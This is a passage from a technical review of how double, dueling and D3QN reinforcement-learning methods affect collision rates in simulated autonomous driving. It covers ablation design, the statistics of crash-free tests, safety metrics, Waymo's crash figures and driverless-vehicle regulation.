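|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | 30 vehicles under IDM and MOBIL | 2,000 episodes | 10 | IDM and MOBIL, no test collision rate | At least one crash |
| Gao and colleagues | 100 vehicles under CARLA's autopilot | Not stated | Not stated | None | 53.3% |
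| Fang and colleagues | Motorway traffic under IDM and MOBIL | 1,000 episodes | 1,000 in the braking test | IDM and MOBIL, 0% in ordinary traffic | 0.1% to 1.0% |
| Wang, Shi and colleagues | 15 vehicles under IDM | 4,000 episodes | 40 | None with a collision rate | 15% (DQN), 6.25% (double DQN) |
| Xie and Liu | Four vehicles at constant speed | 2.5 million updates per seed | 20,000 | Optimiser, 0% | 0.4% |
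| Trumpp and colleagues | One pedestrian | 8,000 episodes per seed | Not stated | Rule-based car, 0% with small errors | 0% to 0.135% |
| Hafidi and colleagues | One vehicle ahead | At least 500 episodes | 1,000 | None | 0.1% |

Apart from the figures with arithmetic errors, all of these rates could be correct, because the difficulty of the scenario alone can change a rate greatly. In Fang and colleagues' study, the rate for the double DQN and TD3 design rose from 1.4% to 24.8% when the vehicle ahead braked suddenly. In Xie and Liu's study, the DQN went from no crashes in 5,000 drives to 53 as the number of conflicting vehicles rose from one to four.

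Traffic density seems to matter less by itself. With about 50% more vehicles on the motorway, one of the two earlier designs crashed a little more often and the other a little less. The denser traffic also slowed both down, which may have offset some of the danger. Whether the car still has a safe option probably matters more. Hafidi and colleagues' car could brake at any time, while Gao and colleagues' network could only choose a lane.

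Inputs can matter more than the choice of algorithm, as PPO's drop from 50.0% to 10.5% showed. Settings and training time also matter, and researchers usually tune their own method more than the ones they compare it with.

For these reasons, the table cannot be used to rank the methods. Hafidi and colleagues' D3QN crashed in 0.1% of drives and Gao and colleagues' DQN in 53.3%, but the first followed a single vehicle while the second had to weave through dense traffic. That difference in tasks might explain most of the gap. A collision rate is informative when another controller is tested in the same situations. Only three of the seven studies report a collision rate for a controller that did not learn. A learned network had the lower rate in only one of those three, in a test with a pedestrian who often misjudged the car's approach.

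## Do the double and dueling changes make driving safer?

Only a few driving studies test this directly, by training a plain DQN and a modified one on the same task and counting the collisions of both. Their results disagree. In one highway study, double DQN crashed in about a quarter fewer test drives than plain DQN. In another, it had more collisions than plain DQN in two of three comparisons.

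### What a fair test needs

An *ablation* is an experiment that changes or removes one component and keeps everything else the same. Double learning is simple to test this way because it changes only the formula for the training target. The dueling design also adds layers, so the plain network it is compared with should have about as many parameters, as in the retrained Atari baseline of Wang and colleagues. Testing both changes properly takes four networks: plain, double, dueling and both combined (D3QN). Testing a new replay method as well would raise the number to eight.

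Each network also needs the same amount of tuning, but not necessarily the same settings, because a learning rate that suits plain DQN may be too high for a dueling network.

Each method needs to be trained with several random seeds because two training runs of the same method can produce networks that drive quite differently. Suppose method A averages a 15% collision rate and method B 13%, and both rates typically vary by 4 points from one run to the next. If researchers train each method once, B will look worse than A about 36% of the time, although it is better. With five runs of each, this falls to 21%, and with 20 runs to 6%. Testing the same two networks for longer does not help, since it only measures those two networks more precisely.

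Giving both methods the same seed does not solve the problem either, because once their updates differ, the two networks choose different actions and their cars encounter different traffic.

Finally, a study should count collisions in new test drives, with learning and random exploration switched off. The junction study by Xie and Liu met most of these conditions. Its four methods also used the same initialisation and hidden layers of the same size, but none was a double or dueling network.

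### Reward curves from one town

In *A Novel Approach to Autonomous Driving*, Khlifi and colleagues trained a DQN and a double DQN for 2,000 episodes in one CARLA town. The DQN's reward fluctuated without a clear trend, while the double DQN's reward rose. They claim "reduced collision rates" for the trained car in their conclusion and a significant reduction in overestimation in their abstract, but they report no collision rates or Q-values for either network. Their results consist of one reward curve per network and two graphs of how exploration declined, with no separate test after training.

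The two networks may also have differed in architecture and training, not just in the target. The double DQN had four convolutional layers and an LSTM, a layer that carries information from one image to the next. Khlifi and colleagues do not state whether the plain DQN had them too. They also mention a preliminary stage, based on an expert driver's behaviour, that sped up training, but do not say whether both networks went through it.

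They blame the plain network's poor curve on its fixed list of actions, insufficient exploration and sensitivity to settings such as the learning rate. But double DQN also needs a fixed list of actions and does nothing to improve exploration, so these weaknesses cannot explain why it did better.

Even a fair comparison of these curves would provide little information about collisions, because the reward function, as printed, gives a stationary car as much reward as a moving one. The study is therefore evidence that one training run received more reward than another, but it provides no evidence about collisions.

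### The opposite result in the same simulator

In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Effects of action space discretization and DQN extensions on algorithm robustness*, Sozuduz (2023) found that double learning made a driver in the CARLA simulator worse. The networks received an overhead image of the traffic and trained for 500,000 steps among 100 other vehicles. Each then drove ten episodes on each of three maps, including the training town.

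Double DQN had lower Q-values than plain DQN, earned less reward in training and had the lowest average test scores of the three networks. Plain DQN earned the most reward in training, but the third network, a DQN with prioritised replay, had the highest test scores, so the training curves alone would not have shown which network tested best.

This comparison is cleaner than the one by Khlifi and colleagues because it was meant to change only the target, but it is very small. An episode lasted at most 100 seconds, so each network drove for less than 17 minutes per map. Sozuduz used one seed, chosen because plain DQN gave roughly average results with it, and it may not be typical for double DQN.

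Training was also short, because the university's supercomputer limited each run to 24 hours. The network updated its weights once every ten steps, or about 49,000 times, compared with 2.5 million in Xie and Liu's study. Some reward curves were still rising when training ended.

The program refreshed the target network every 500 steps, so it was never more than 50 updates behind the online network. With networks this similar, the double DQN target may have been close to the ordinary one, which makes chance a more plausible reason for the gap in performance.

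Sozuduz suggests that double learning caused underestimation, as in the two-lane problem of Ren and colleagues. The lower Q-values do not show this, because a car that earns less reward should have lower Q-values even if every estimate is exact.

The thesis gives no collision counts, so the lower reward might reflect more crashes, slower driving or worse lane keeping.

### More actions, higher Q-values

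The thesis also tested plain DQN with three, five or seven values each for steering and acceleration, which gives 9, 25 or 49 combinations over the same range. As the number of combinations increased, Q-values rose exponentially, learning slowed, and rewards fell in both training and testing.

Scores also varied less between test episodes. Sozuduz takes this as a sign of more consistent behaviour, but a car that fails early in every episode would also have consistent scores.

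The formula of van Hasselt and colleagues predicts much less growth in overestimation, only about a fifth when the number of actions rises from nine to 49. A finer list of actions also leaves less experience for each one, which makes the estimation errors larger. These errors may also have compounded during training, as they did in the Atari experiments where Q-values rose above any possible return.

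Double learning should help most when there are many actions to choose from. Sozuduz recommends testing this in future work, but the settings listed in the thesis suggest that the double DQN used the shortest list of actions, where overestimation was lowest. Even with a longer list, double learning might not have removed the bias. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* found that more actions increased the bias of both methods, upwards for Q-learning and downwards for double Q-learning.

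These results do not show that a short list of steering values is better in general. Toromanoff and colleagues' car drove better with nine or 27 values than with five. The longer lists in the thesis may have needed more than 500,000 steps.

### A highway study with two changes at once

*Dual-Priority Delayed Deep Double Q-Network (DPD3QN)*, the highway study by Li and colleagues, reports test results related to collisions. It compares plain DQN, double DQN and DPD3QN, which is a D3QN with a new replay scheme.

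| | DQN | Double DQN | DPD3QN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of training episodes, out of 30 steps | 22.79 | 24.66 | 27.34 |
| Training episodes longer than 27 steps, out of 5,000 | 474 | 1,709 | 2,945 |
| Drives completed in the first test | 44.8% | 58.8% | 70.6% |
| Drives completed in the second test | 43.5% | 56.9% | 65.7% |

The network trained on four lanes. The first test used three lanes, and the second also reduced how often the network could choose an action, from every second to every 2 seconds.

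Double DQN beat plain DQN by 14.0 points in the first test and 13.4 in the second, but the abstract wrongly implies that it did worse in the first. The abstract lists the baselines as "DQN and DDQN" and gives DPD3QN's gains over them in that test as 11.8 and 25.8 points, "respectively". The table shows that DPD3QN led double DQN by 11.8 points and plain DQN by 25.8.

A drive in these tests ends either at the time limit or in a collision, so every uncompleted drive should be a crash. If so, DQN crashed in 55.2% of drives in the first test and double DQN in 41.2%, a reduction of about a quarter. Each network was tested on 1,000 drives, so chance differences between test drives cannot explain such a gap. Chance differences in training could explain it, and Li and colleagues report no repeated runs to check this.

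The training figures make the networks look safer than they were. DPD3QN averaged 27.34 steps out of 30 in training but crashed in 29.4% of drives in the first test.

The networks may also still have been learning. In the second test, DPD3QN reportedly avoided collisions after round 733 and double DQN after round 827. If this test also had 1,000 rounds and DPD3QN did not crash in the last 267, it crashed in 47% of the first 733. A network that had stopped learning would not improve like that in the same kind of traffic.

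Li and colleagues state that they used the trained networks without adjustment, but they credit DPD3QN's result in the first test partly to its ability to update the target network's parameters. If the networks were still learning, the percentages partly measure how quickly each one adapted to the new road.

DPD3QN's lead over double DQN, 11.8 points in one test and 8.8 in the other, could come from the dueling design, the replay scheme or both. The replay scheme prioritises steps where the network's estimate was far off. It also gives emergency braking and lane changes three times the weight of ordinary driving, which could plausibly reduce crashes even without a dueling network. On Atari, removing prioritised replay reduced Rainbow's performance far more than removing the dueling design did.

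Two of the four reviewers of *Dual-Priority Delayed Deep Double Q-Network (DPD3QN)* noticed this, according to the published peer reviews. One asked for comparisons with a D3QN and with models that use the new replay scheme. The other asked for an ablation and the code, and pointed out that the graphs had no error bars. Li and colleagues replied that an ablation was "beyond the intended scope of this paper" and that more variants might dilute its focus. They answered the request for code by saying that all the data were already in the manuscript. The journal published the paper without the ablation.

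Testing two more networks, a D3QN with ordinary replay and a double DQN with the new replay scheme, would have helped considerably to separate the effect of dueling from that of the replay scheme. This problem is larger in studies that adopt all of Rainbow. *Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits the combination of double learning, dueling networks, prioritised replay and distributional learning with better sensitivity to rare events such as collisions, so a designer cannot tell from this claim which part to keep.

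### A cleaner comparison on recorded traffic

Yildirim, Mozaffari and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction Based Decision Making for Autonomous Highway Driving*, came closer to a proper ablation. They trained five kinds of DQN, each with at most one modification, to choose between changing lane left, changing lane right and staying in lane. The Intelligent Driver Model controlled the speed. The surrounding traffic came from drone recordings of a German motorway, with 15 recordings for training and 15 others for testing.

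Besides plain, double and dueling networks, they tested an averaged DQN, which averages its last five value estimates, and a noisy DQN, which explores by adding noise to its weights. They also trained each network with extra information about when nearby vehicles would change lanes, taken either from the recordings themselves or from a prediction model. The figures are average numbers of collisions over 45 tests:

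| Network | No lane-change information | True times | Predicted times |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 12.73 | 10.84 | 12.44 |
| Double DQN | 13.11 | 12.60 | 12.02 |
| Dueling DQN | 13.82 | 11.40 | 12.57 |
| Averaged DQN | 12.33 | 9.53 | 9.93 |
| Noisy DQN | 11.55 | 10.93 | 11.53 |

The dueling network had more collisions than plain DQN in all three columns, and double DQN had more in two. Yildirim and colleagues think the small number of actions may be the reason, and compare their result with the dueling network's failure in the Atari game Freeway, which also has three actions and traffic to avoid. This explanation fits the maze test by Wang and colleagues, where the dueling design learned no faster with five actions, but it doesn't explain why the design would increase collisions.

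Chance could explain the apparent harm from both changes. Without lane-change information, double DQN's disadvantage was 0.4 collisions and the dueling network's was 1.1. If collisions occurred independently, an average of about 13 over 45 tests would have a standard error of about 0.5, and the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about 0.8. Variation between training runs would add to this uncertainty, and the paper reports neither the number of seeds nor any measure of spread.

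Yildirim and colleagues acknowledge that some collisions were unavoidable because the recorded vehicles could not react to the car. For instance, a recorded vehicle could drive into it from behind. Such crashes affect every network and make real differences between them harder to see. The researchers also do not report how much driving one test contained, so the averages cannot be converted into a collision rate.

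All five networks reached the maximum score in training, but their collision averages without lane-change information ranged from 11.55 to 13.82. This casts further doubt on studies that judge safety by training curves.

The extra information about lane-change times mattered more than either the double or the dueling change. True lane-change times reduced collisions by 13% on average across the five networks, and predicted times reduced them by 8%. The study did not test a D3QN, which combines double learning with the dueling design.

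### Faster learning on other tasks

Some of the better results for these methods come from vehicles that do not drive on roads and mostly concern how quickly a network learns. *A Neuromorphic Reinforcement Learning Framework for Efficient Pathfinding* (2026) compared a plain and a dueling DQN on steering a single warehouse vehicle. The dueling network learned slightly faster at first, but both ended at about the same level of performance.

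When training is short, a method that only learns faster can look more capable. *Optimizing Path Planning using Deep Reinforcement Learning for UGVs in Precision Agriculture* (2026) trained a simulated farm vehicle to reach a goal on a grid. On an 8 × 8 grid, DQN, double DQN and D3QN performed about equally well. After 10,000 training steps on a 10 × 10 grid with many obstacles, D3QN reached the goal in every episode, double DQN reached it in 25% of episodes, and DQN had not learned the task. DQN might have caught up with more training. Road-driving studies that stop training after a fixed number of episodes have the same weakness.

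Double learning made a larger difference in *A Large Language Model-Enhanced Q-learning for Capacitated Vehicle Routing Problem* (2025), which plans delivery routes and measures performance by an average gap, where lower is better. Removing double learning from its basic DQN raised the gap from 31.9% to 44.7%, while removing the dueling design raised it only to 34.6%. The ablation result is clear, but it concerns route planning and does not measure collisions.

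### Value error and crashes

The usual argument for double DQN in a car is that double learning reduces overestimation, and that less overestimation leads to better decisions. To test the second claim, researchers would have to measure overestimation and decision quality on the same drives. They could record the Q-value of each chosen action, compare it with the discounted reward that followed, and check whether the networks with smaller errors also had fewer collisions.

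None of the four road-driving comparisons did this:

| Study | Q-values of double DQN against DQN | Test collisions of double DQN against DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Khlifi and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported |
| Sozuduz | Lower | Not reported |
| Li and colleagues | Not reported | About a quarter fewer crashes |
| Yildirim and colleagues | Not reported | 3% more, 16% more and 3% fewer |

Li and colleagues say their experiments examined the suppression of overestimation and claim success, but they report no Q-values. The junction test by Wang, Shi and colleagues also favoured double DQN, but it adds little evidence because it used only 40 drives per network.

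These studies do not establish that double learning or the dueling design makes driving safer. The best support for double learning comes from one highway study, in which the networks may have kept learning during the test. The only collision counts here for the dueling design without other changes are slightly unfavourable.

There are also reasons to expect only a loose connection between reducing overestimation and driving more safely. Overestimation does harm only when it is uneven, as *ADDQ* also notes, so a method could halve the average error and still rank braking below carrying on in the few situations where the ranking matters. The Atari results of Nagarajan and colleagues also suggest a loose connection, because their least biased networks did not play best.

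In Yildirim and colleagues' study, averaged DQN had fewer collisions than plain DQN in all three columns. With predicted lane changes, the gap of 2.5 collisions was too large to come from chance in the test drives alone. Averaging is meant to make the estimates steadier, so random error might matter as much as bias, but this explanation is a guess because the errors were not measured.

*Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2021) offers a more direct hint. Using eight seeds per method, it compared DQN and the actor-critic method SAC with versions that learn the range of possible returns instead of only the average. On a curved road, these versions had significantly fewer collisions. At a pedestrian crossing they made little difference, which the study attributes to DQN and SAC already estimating the expected reward well there. Better value estimates may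 therefore prevent crashes mainly where the original estimates were poor. The version with the highest average reward had a higher collision rate than others with lower average rewards.

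## What do the reported safety figures measure, and how much testing would be enough?

A car that earns less reward can be the safer one, so average reward cannot stand in for safety. Collision rates are more useful, but they depend on what researchers divide by. Driving studies commonly report nine kinds of figure:

| Measure | What it counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | All the points earned in a drive | Rare crashes, which hardly change the average |
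| Episode length | Steps before the drive ends | Whether the car went anywhere |
| Success rate | Drives that meet the study's definition of success | Near misses, and how bad the failures were |
| Collisions per episode | Crashes divided by drives | How far each drive went |
| Collisions per kilometre | Crashes divided by distance | How difficult the road was |
| Collisions per 1,000 steps | Crashes divided by decisions | How long a step lasts |
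| Impact speed | Speed at the moment of a crash | How often crashes happen |
| Time to collision (TTC) | Gap divided by closing speed | Close following at equal speeds |
| Minimum gap | Smallest distance to another road user | How fast the car was going |

Suppose that a car crashes once in 1,000 drives, and that each drive lasts 30 seconds at 25 m/s (90 km/h). All of these figures describe that car:

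| Unit | Result |
|---|---|
| Per drive | 0.1%, or 99.9% without a crash |
| Per 1,000 steps, with ten decisions a second | 0.003 |
| Per 1,000 steps, with one decision a second | 0.03 |
| Per hour | One crash every 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Per kilometre | One crash every 750 km |

The braking D3QN of Hafidi and colleagues had a success rate of 99.9%, failing once in 1,000 drives of 30 seconds, or about 8.3 hours of driving. At an average speed of 90 km/h, that is one failure every 750 km. A person who crashed that often and drove 20,000 km a year would crash about 27 times a year.

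Some studies combine safety and other measures in a single score. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, give the success rate a weight of 80% and average speed, as a share of the maximum allowed, a weight of 20%. In dense traffic at two junctions with traffic lights, cars using the conventional IDM rules crashed in 3% of drives and cars using the actor-critic method SAC crashed in 26%. SAC still scored slightly higher, at 0.84 against 0.83. SAC's score also seems to be wrong, because with its success rate of 74% the formula gives at most 0.79 unless the car averaged more than the maximum speed.

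Time to collision (TTC) and minimum gap describe how close a car came to a crash. A car 3 metres behind a lorry at the same speed has an infinite TTC because the gap is not closing, yet it would probably hit the lorry if the lorry braked hard. Minimum gap leaves out speed. A gap of one metre is normal when a car creeps past a parked van but alarming at 90 km/h.

### A low collision rate from a car that hardly moves

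Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DriveVLM-RL*, report most of these measures side by side. They used a vision-language model, which relates images to text, to reward driving policies in CARLA, and compared the result with 11 other reward designs. The policies are actor-critic ones, but a D3QN study could report the same figures. Each method drove ten test routes with each of three seeds. The table shows five of the methods, with collisions per kilometre calculated from the other columns:

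| Method | Distance per drive | Success rate | Collisions per drive | Collisions per km | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIRL-SAC | 1.5 m | 0% | 0.07 | About 45 | 0.29 km/h |
| Chen-SAC | 162 m | 50% | 0.50 | 3.1 | 16.04 km/h |
| ChatScene-PPO | 128 m | 40% | 0.60 | 4.7 | 6.05 km/h |
| VLM-RL | 138 m | 40% | 0.10 | 0.7 | 10.09 km/h |
| DriveVLM-RL | 187 m | 57% | 0.20 | 1.1 | 1.75 km/h |

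TIRL-SAC, whose only reward is a penalty for collisions, has the fewest collisions per drive in this table but by far the most per kilometre, because it moved less than the length of a car. Collisions per drive alone would make it look like the safest of the five.

The fuller figures also let readers question the paper's conclusion. Huang and colleagues emphasise that DriveVLM-RL had the highest success rate and much gentler impacts than VLM-RL, their earlier method. Yet VLM-RL had half as many collisions per drive and about a third fewer per kilometre. Neither difference is strong evidence, because each method was tested on only 30 drives, with about three collisions for VLM-RL and six for DriveVLM-RL. The success rates of DriveVLM-RL and Chen-SAC also differ by only two drives, 17 against 15.

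Two measures in the paper do not have the same meaning throughout. DriveVLM-RL's average impact speed in training was 0.004 km/h because the average counts every control step without a collision as zero, whereas the test average covers only collisions. TIRL-SAC had 131 collisions per kilometre in training, although its collision rate of 8.3% over an average of 14 metres would give about 6. This may be because the figure averages the rates of separate drives, so that one crash after 2 metres contributes 500 collisions per kilometre. Dividing all collisions by the total distance would give each metre equal weight.

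### How well near-miss scores match collisions

Since collisions are rare in a good system, near misses could provide more information from the same number of drives, if the scores that identify them are reliable. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Trajectory Is Safer?*, tested such scores on DeepAccident, a collection of simulated traffic scenes with recorded collisions. They scored 1,656 4-second clips and measured how often a score ranked a random clip with a collision as riskier than a random clip without one. On this measure, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

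| Score | Agreement with collisions |
|---|---|
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a formula for safe distances | 0.53 |
| TTC, from the paths the vehicles actually took | 0.65 |
| Post-encroachment time, the interval between two road users occupying the same spot | 0.67 |
| TTC, assuming vehicles continue their current motion | 0.68 |
| FutureRisk, the new learned score | 0.79 |

Time-to-collision (TTC) is one of the most common near-miss measures, but on this test it ranked the wrong clip as riskier about a third of the time. Even the version that used the vehicles' actual paths missed some contacts, because it checks for overlap only at separate moments. In one clip with a recorded collision, this version showed no danger in any of the 41 frames.

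FutureRisk did better, but it had trained on other clips from the same collection, while most of its rivals had not. A second collection had no collision labels of its own, so it offered no independent check of the lead. Luo and colleagues also found that a score can agree better with collisions while getting worse at grading near misses. When they removed the part of the training that concerns emergency braking and swerving, agreement with collisions rose from 0.79 to 0.82, but the score's correlation with how hard the vehicles had to brake or swerve in collision-free clips fell from 0.28 to 0.08.

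They then used the score to rank four driving systems on 13 to 15 clips each. FutureRisk and the collision rate gave different orders for the last two systems, almost entirely because of one clip in which a car closed rapidly on another but did not touch it within the 4 seconds. It is reasonable for a safety score to reflect such an event, but a single clip should not decide a ranking.

A longer time to collision (TTC) is a sign of wider margins, as in the lane-change study by Zhang and colleagues, but there is no fixed rate for converting it into fewer crashes. To establish a rate for a Q-network, researchers would have to run enough drives to observe both TTC and crashes.

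### What a test without collisions proves

Many studies report no collisions. If a car has the same chance *p* of crashing in each drive, and the drives are independent, the chance of *n* drives without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This result is called the *rule of three*, and it gives 3/n as the 95% upper limit on the crash rate after *n* drives without a crash. A car with a higher crash rate would crash at least once in more than 95% of tests of *n* drives.

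| Clean drives | Highest rate not excluded | The same rate, with 750 m per drive |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | One crash per 2.9 km |
| 100 | 3% | One crash per 25 km |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | One crash per 250 km |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | One crash per 5,000 km |

(For 10 drives, the approximation would give 30%, so the table uses the exact value.)

A thousand 30-second drives at 25 m/s cover 750 km. Even if none ends in a crash, that is too little driving to rule out an average of one crash every 250 km. Small tests are still common. *IntNet* (2026), a study of cooperating automated cars, checked its results over 100 test episodes. Even with no collisions in 100 episodes, a collision rate of 3% would remain possible. The study also counts an episode with several crashed cars as one collision, so its rate can be lower than the average number of crashed cars per episode.

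The rule fails if the drives are not independent. A trained Q-network without random exploration always chooses the same action in the same state. If the other vehicles also start in the same places and follow fixed rules, 100 drives are one drive repeated 100 times. Zhang and colleagues reported no collisions in 400 episodes across four scenarios, which would give an upper limit of 0.75% on the collision rate if the episodes were independent. If each scenario always played out the same way, the test contained only four different drives, and the limit would be 53%.

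The result also applies only to the driving conditions tested. For example, crash-free tests following a single predictable vehicle give no upper bound on the crash rate at a busy junction.

### Seeds, checkpoints and the 79 collisions

When a test does produce collisions, the collision rate can be estimated with a confidence interval. The DQN of Xie and Liu had 79 collisions in 20,000 drives across a junction, or 0.395%. Treating the drives as independent gives a 95% interval of about 0.31% to 0.49%. No drive lasted more than 20 seconds, so at the intended speed of 5 m/s each covered at most 100 metres. That implies an average of at least one collision every 25 km, though all of this driving was across junctions.

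The interval is probably too narrow, because only five networks made the 20,000 drives. Each network drove 4,000 times with the same learned weights, so a network that misjudges one kind of gap will misjudge it repeatedly. All five also started from the same 4,000 situations, so a situation in which every network collided would add five collisions to the total but reveal only one weakness.

Xie and Liu don't report collisions separately for each network, so the effect can't be calculated from their results. To illustrate how large it could be, suppose the five networks crashed 4, 8, 16, 20 and 31 times, which also adds up to 79. Their collision rates would range from 0.1% to 0.78%. An interval based on the spread between the five networks, which is the relevant one for predicting the method's average performance, would run from about 0.07% to 0.72%.

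Collision rates can vary this much between training runs of the same method. Huang and colleagues report an average of 0.20 collisions per drive for DriveVLM-RL, with a standard deviation of 0.26 across three networks trained from different random seeds. If each network drove the ten routes once, the only split that fits those numbers is five collisions for one network, one for another and none for the third. A study that trained only the third network could have reported no collisions.

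An average over seeds measures how well the training method works, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to use a D3QN at all. A car on the road runs a single network, so its developer also needs test results for that network. The developer can train five networks and keep the best, but then has to test that one again, because part of its good result may have been luck.

The same applies to *checkpoints*, the copies of a network that a program saves during training. Performance rises and falls as training goes on, and researchers often report the best copy. If 20 copies each have a true crash rate of 3% per drive, and each is tested on 100 drives with independent results, there is a 62% chance that at least one copy has no collisions. Reporting that copy's test result would give a crash rate of 0% when the true rate is 3%.

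Xie and Liu avoided this problem by testing on drives they had not used to choose the checkpoint. They chose it by reward. Choosing by collisions would hardly have worked with only 500 validation drives, because a network that crashes in 0.4% of drives has a 13% chance of no collisions in 500, and one that crashes half as often has a 37% chance. To find the safest checkpoint, the validation set would have to be many times larger or contain mainly dangerous situations.

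### Human drivers and robotaxis

Even the largest of these simulated tests is small compared with the distances that people drive between crashes. Waymo, a driverless taxi company, gives a US national figure of 3.3 vehicles in police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022. The number of crashes was lower, at 1.9 per million miles, because an average crash involves about 1.8 vehicles. The figure of 3.3 is the right comparison for a study of one automated car, because such a study also measures how often a vehicle is involved in a crash.

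For deaths, NHTSA (2026), the US road safety agency, estimates 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024. The estimate for the first quarter of 2026 in NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) is 0.99. The rule of three gives the clean distance needed to show that a car is no worse than each human rate:

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Distance needed without one | Equivalent 30-second drives at 25 m/s |
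|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash, US, 2022 | 3.3 | 1.5 million km | 2 million |
| Crash with any injury, Waymo's areas | 3.77 | 1.3 million km | 1.7 million |
| Crash with serious injury or death, Waymo's areas | 0.21 | 23 million km | 31 million |
| Death, US, 2025 | 0.011 | 439 million km | 585 million |

The injury rate in Waymo's areas is higher than the national rate for all police-reported crashes. The Waymo-area rate covers city streets, is weighted toward the districts where Waymo drives most, and is adjusted for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police.

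The car that crashes every 750 km would have about 650 times the police-reported US crash rate per kilometre. Since 60% of crashes with only property damage go unreported, the true ratio would be lower, but still in the hundreds.

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, which is 82% below the human rate of 3.77. The published percentages imply about three crashes involving serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected for average drivers over the same distance. Given a count of three, the true expected number for Waymo could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 is less than a sixth of the human figure.

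Waymo calculated these numbers itself, but from crash reports that US law requires and anyone can download. A peer-reviewed analysis used the same methods at 56.7 million miles. The human crash rates used for comparison are somewhat uncertain, because Waymo has no uncertainty interval for its correction for unreported injuries and cannot adjust for the time of day. These rates also exclude freeways. They include drunk and distracted drivers, so they describe the average driver rather than a careful one.

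Crash rates also miss some kinds of dangerous driving. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026, over cases in which Waymo cars passed stopped school buses with flashing red lights. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, an incident registry entry, most of the reported cases happened after Waymo had installed a software fix. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, so these violations would not raise its crash rate.

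California also barred Waymo's cars from state freeways after three of them drove into restricted construction zones. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, Waymo again reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem. A simulator study that measures only collisions would also miss failures that cause no collision, and its traffic may not include a school bus or a construction zone.

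Waymo's record shows how much driving it took to establish a low rate of serious crashes on real roads. It provides no evidence about Q-networks, because it comes from a complete system with its own sensors, maps and safety checks.

### Can better scenarios replace miles?

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND calculated that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers at the time. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate precisely, or showing that the cars were modestly safer than human drivers, would take billions of miles. They concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test driving alone.

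Waymo has now driven almost that distance, but mostly with paying passengers, after the decision to release. Its software also changed over those miles. The combined miles of different versions are evidence about the next version only if updates rarely make the car worse, and the school bus fix shows that an update can fail to solve even the problem it was written for.

The usual reply to Kalra and Paddock is that most miles are uneventful, so testers should concentrate on the dangerous ones. Suppose another car cuts in sharply once every 10,000 km, and an automated car should crash in no more than one in 1,000 of these encounters. On the road, that limit equals one such crash per 10 million km, and confirming that the car meets it would take 30 million km without such a crash. In a simulator, 3,000 independent cut-ins without a crash would be enough. If each takes 200 metres, the total is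 600 km, which is 1/50,000 of the road distance.

To get an overall crash rate, testers repeat this for each kind of hazard, multiply the hazard's frequency by the chance that it leads to a crash, and add up the results. In the study by Fang and colleagues, an earlier design with a double DQN crashed in 24.8% of drives where a vehicle ahead braked suddenly. Such crashes would add about 0.0025 percentage points to the overall crash rate if sudden braking happened in one drive in 10,000, and about 0.25 points if it happened in one in 100. The test shows a serious weakness in the design but cannot show how often it would cause crashes on a motorway.

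*Accelerated testing* applies the same idea within a simulation by making dangerous behaviour more common than it is on the road. Testers then weight each crash by the natural probability of the behaviour involved, divided by that behaviour's probability in the test. Suppose that very hard braking occurs in one in 1,000 encounters on the road but in half of those in the test. Each crash with hard braking then counts as 0.001/0.5, or 0.002 of a crash. Feng and colleagues reported in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023) that a method of this kind could make testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

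The reduction in testing depends on assumptions that the tests cannot check. If testers assume that hard braking occurs in one of 1,000 encounters but it occurs in one of 100, their estimate of the crash rate due to hard braking will be ten times too low, however many drives they run, and the statistical interval around it will be narrow and wrong. The estimate also leaves out crashes from any hazard that nobody thought to include. Simulated drivers must react like real ones after the dangerous moment begins, and the simulated brakes, tyres and sensors must behave like the car's own.

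Road testing is an inefficient way to measure rare crashes, but testers can use it to find hazards that nobody listed and to estimate how often each hazard occurs. This takes much less driving than waiting for deaths, because near misses and unexpected situations are far more common.

The first steps in testing a D3QN would take few resources because they can be done in simulation. Researchers could test each trained network separately on many thousands of randomly varied hazards, report collisions by hazard and by network, and publish how far the car drove. They would still need road data to estimate a crash rate from those results.

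### What approval rules ask for

Regulators have largely avoided setting a mileage target. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle forum adopted its first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, lists it as number 185. Countries have six months after formal notification to object, so the regulation could not take effect before late December 2026.

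The January draft described in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* sets a qualitative standard. A system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". This is a harder benchmark than the average driver Waymo uses for comparison, and nobody has a reliable crash rate for such careful drivers.

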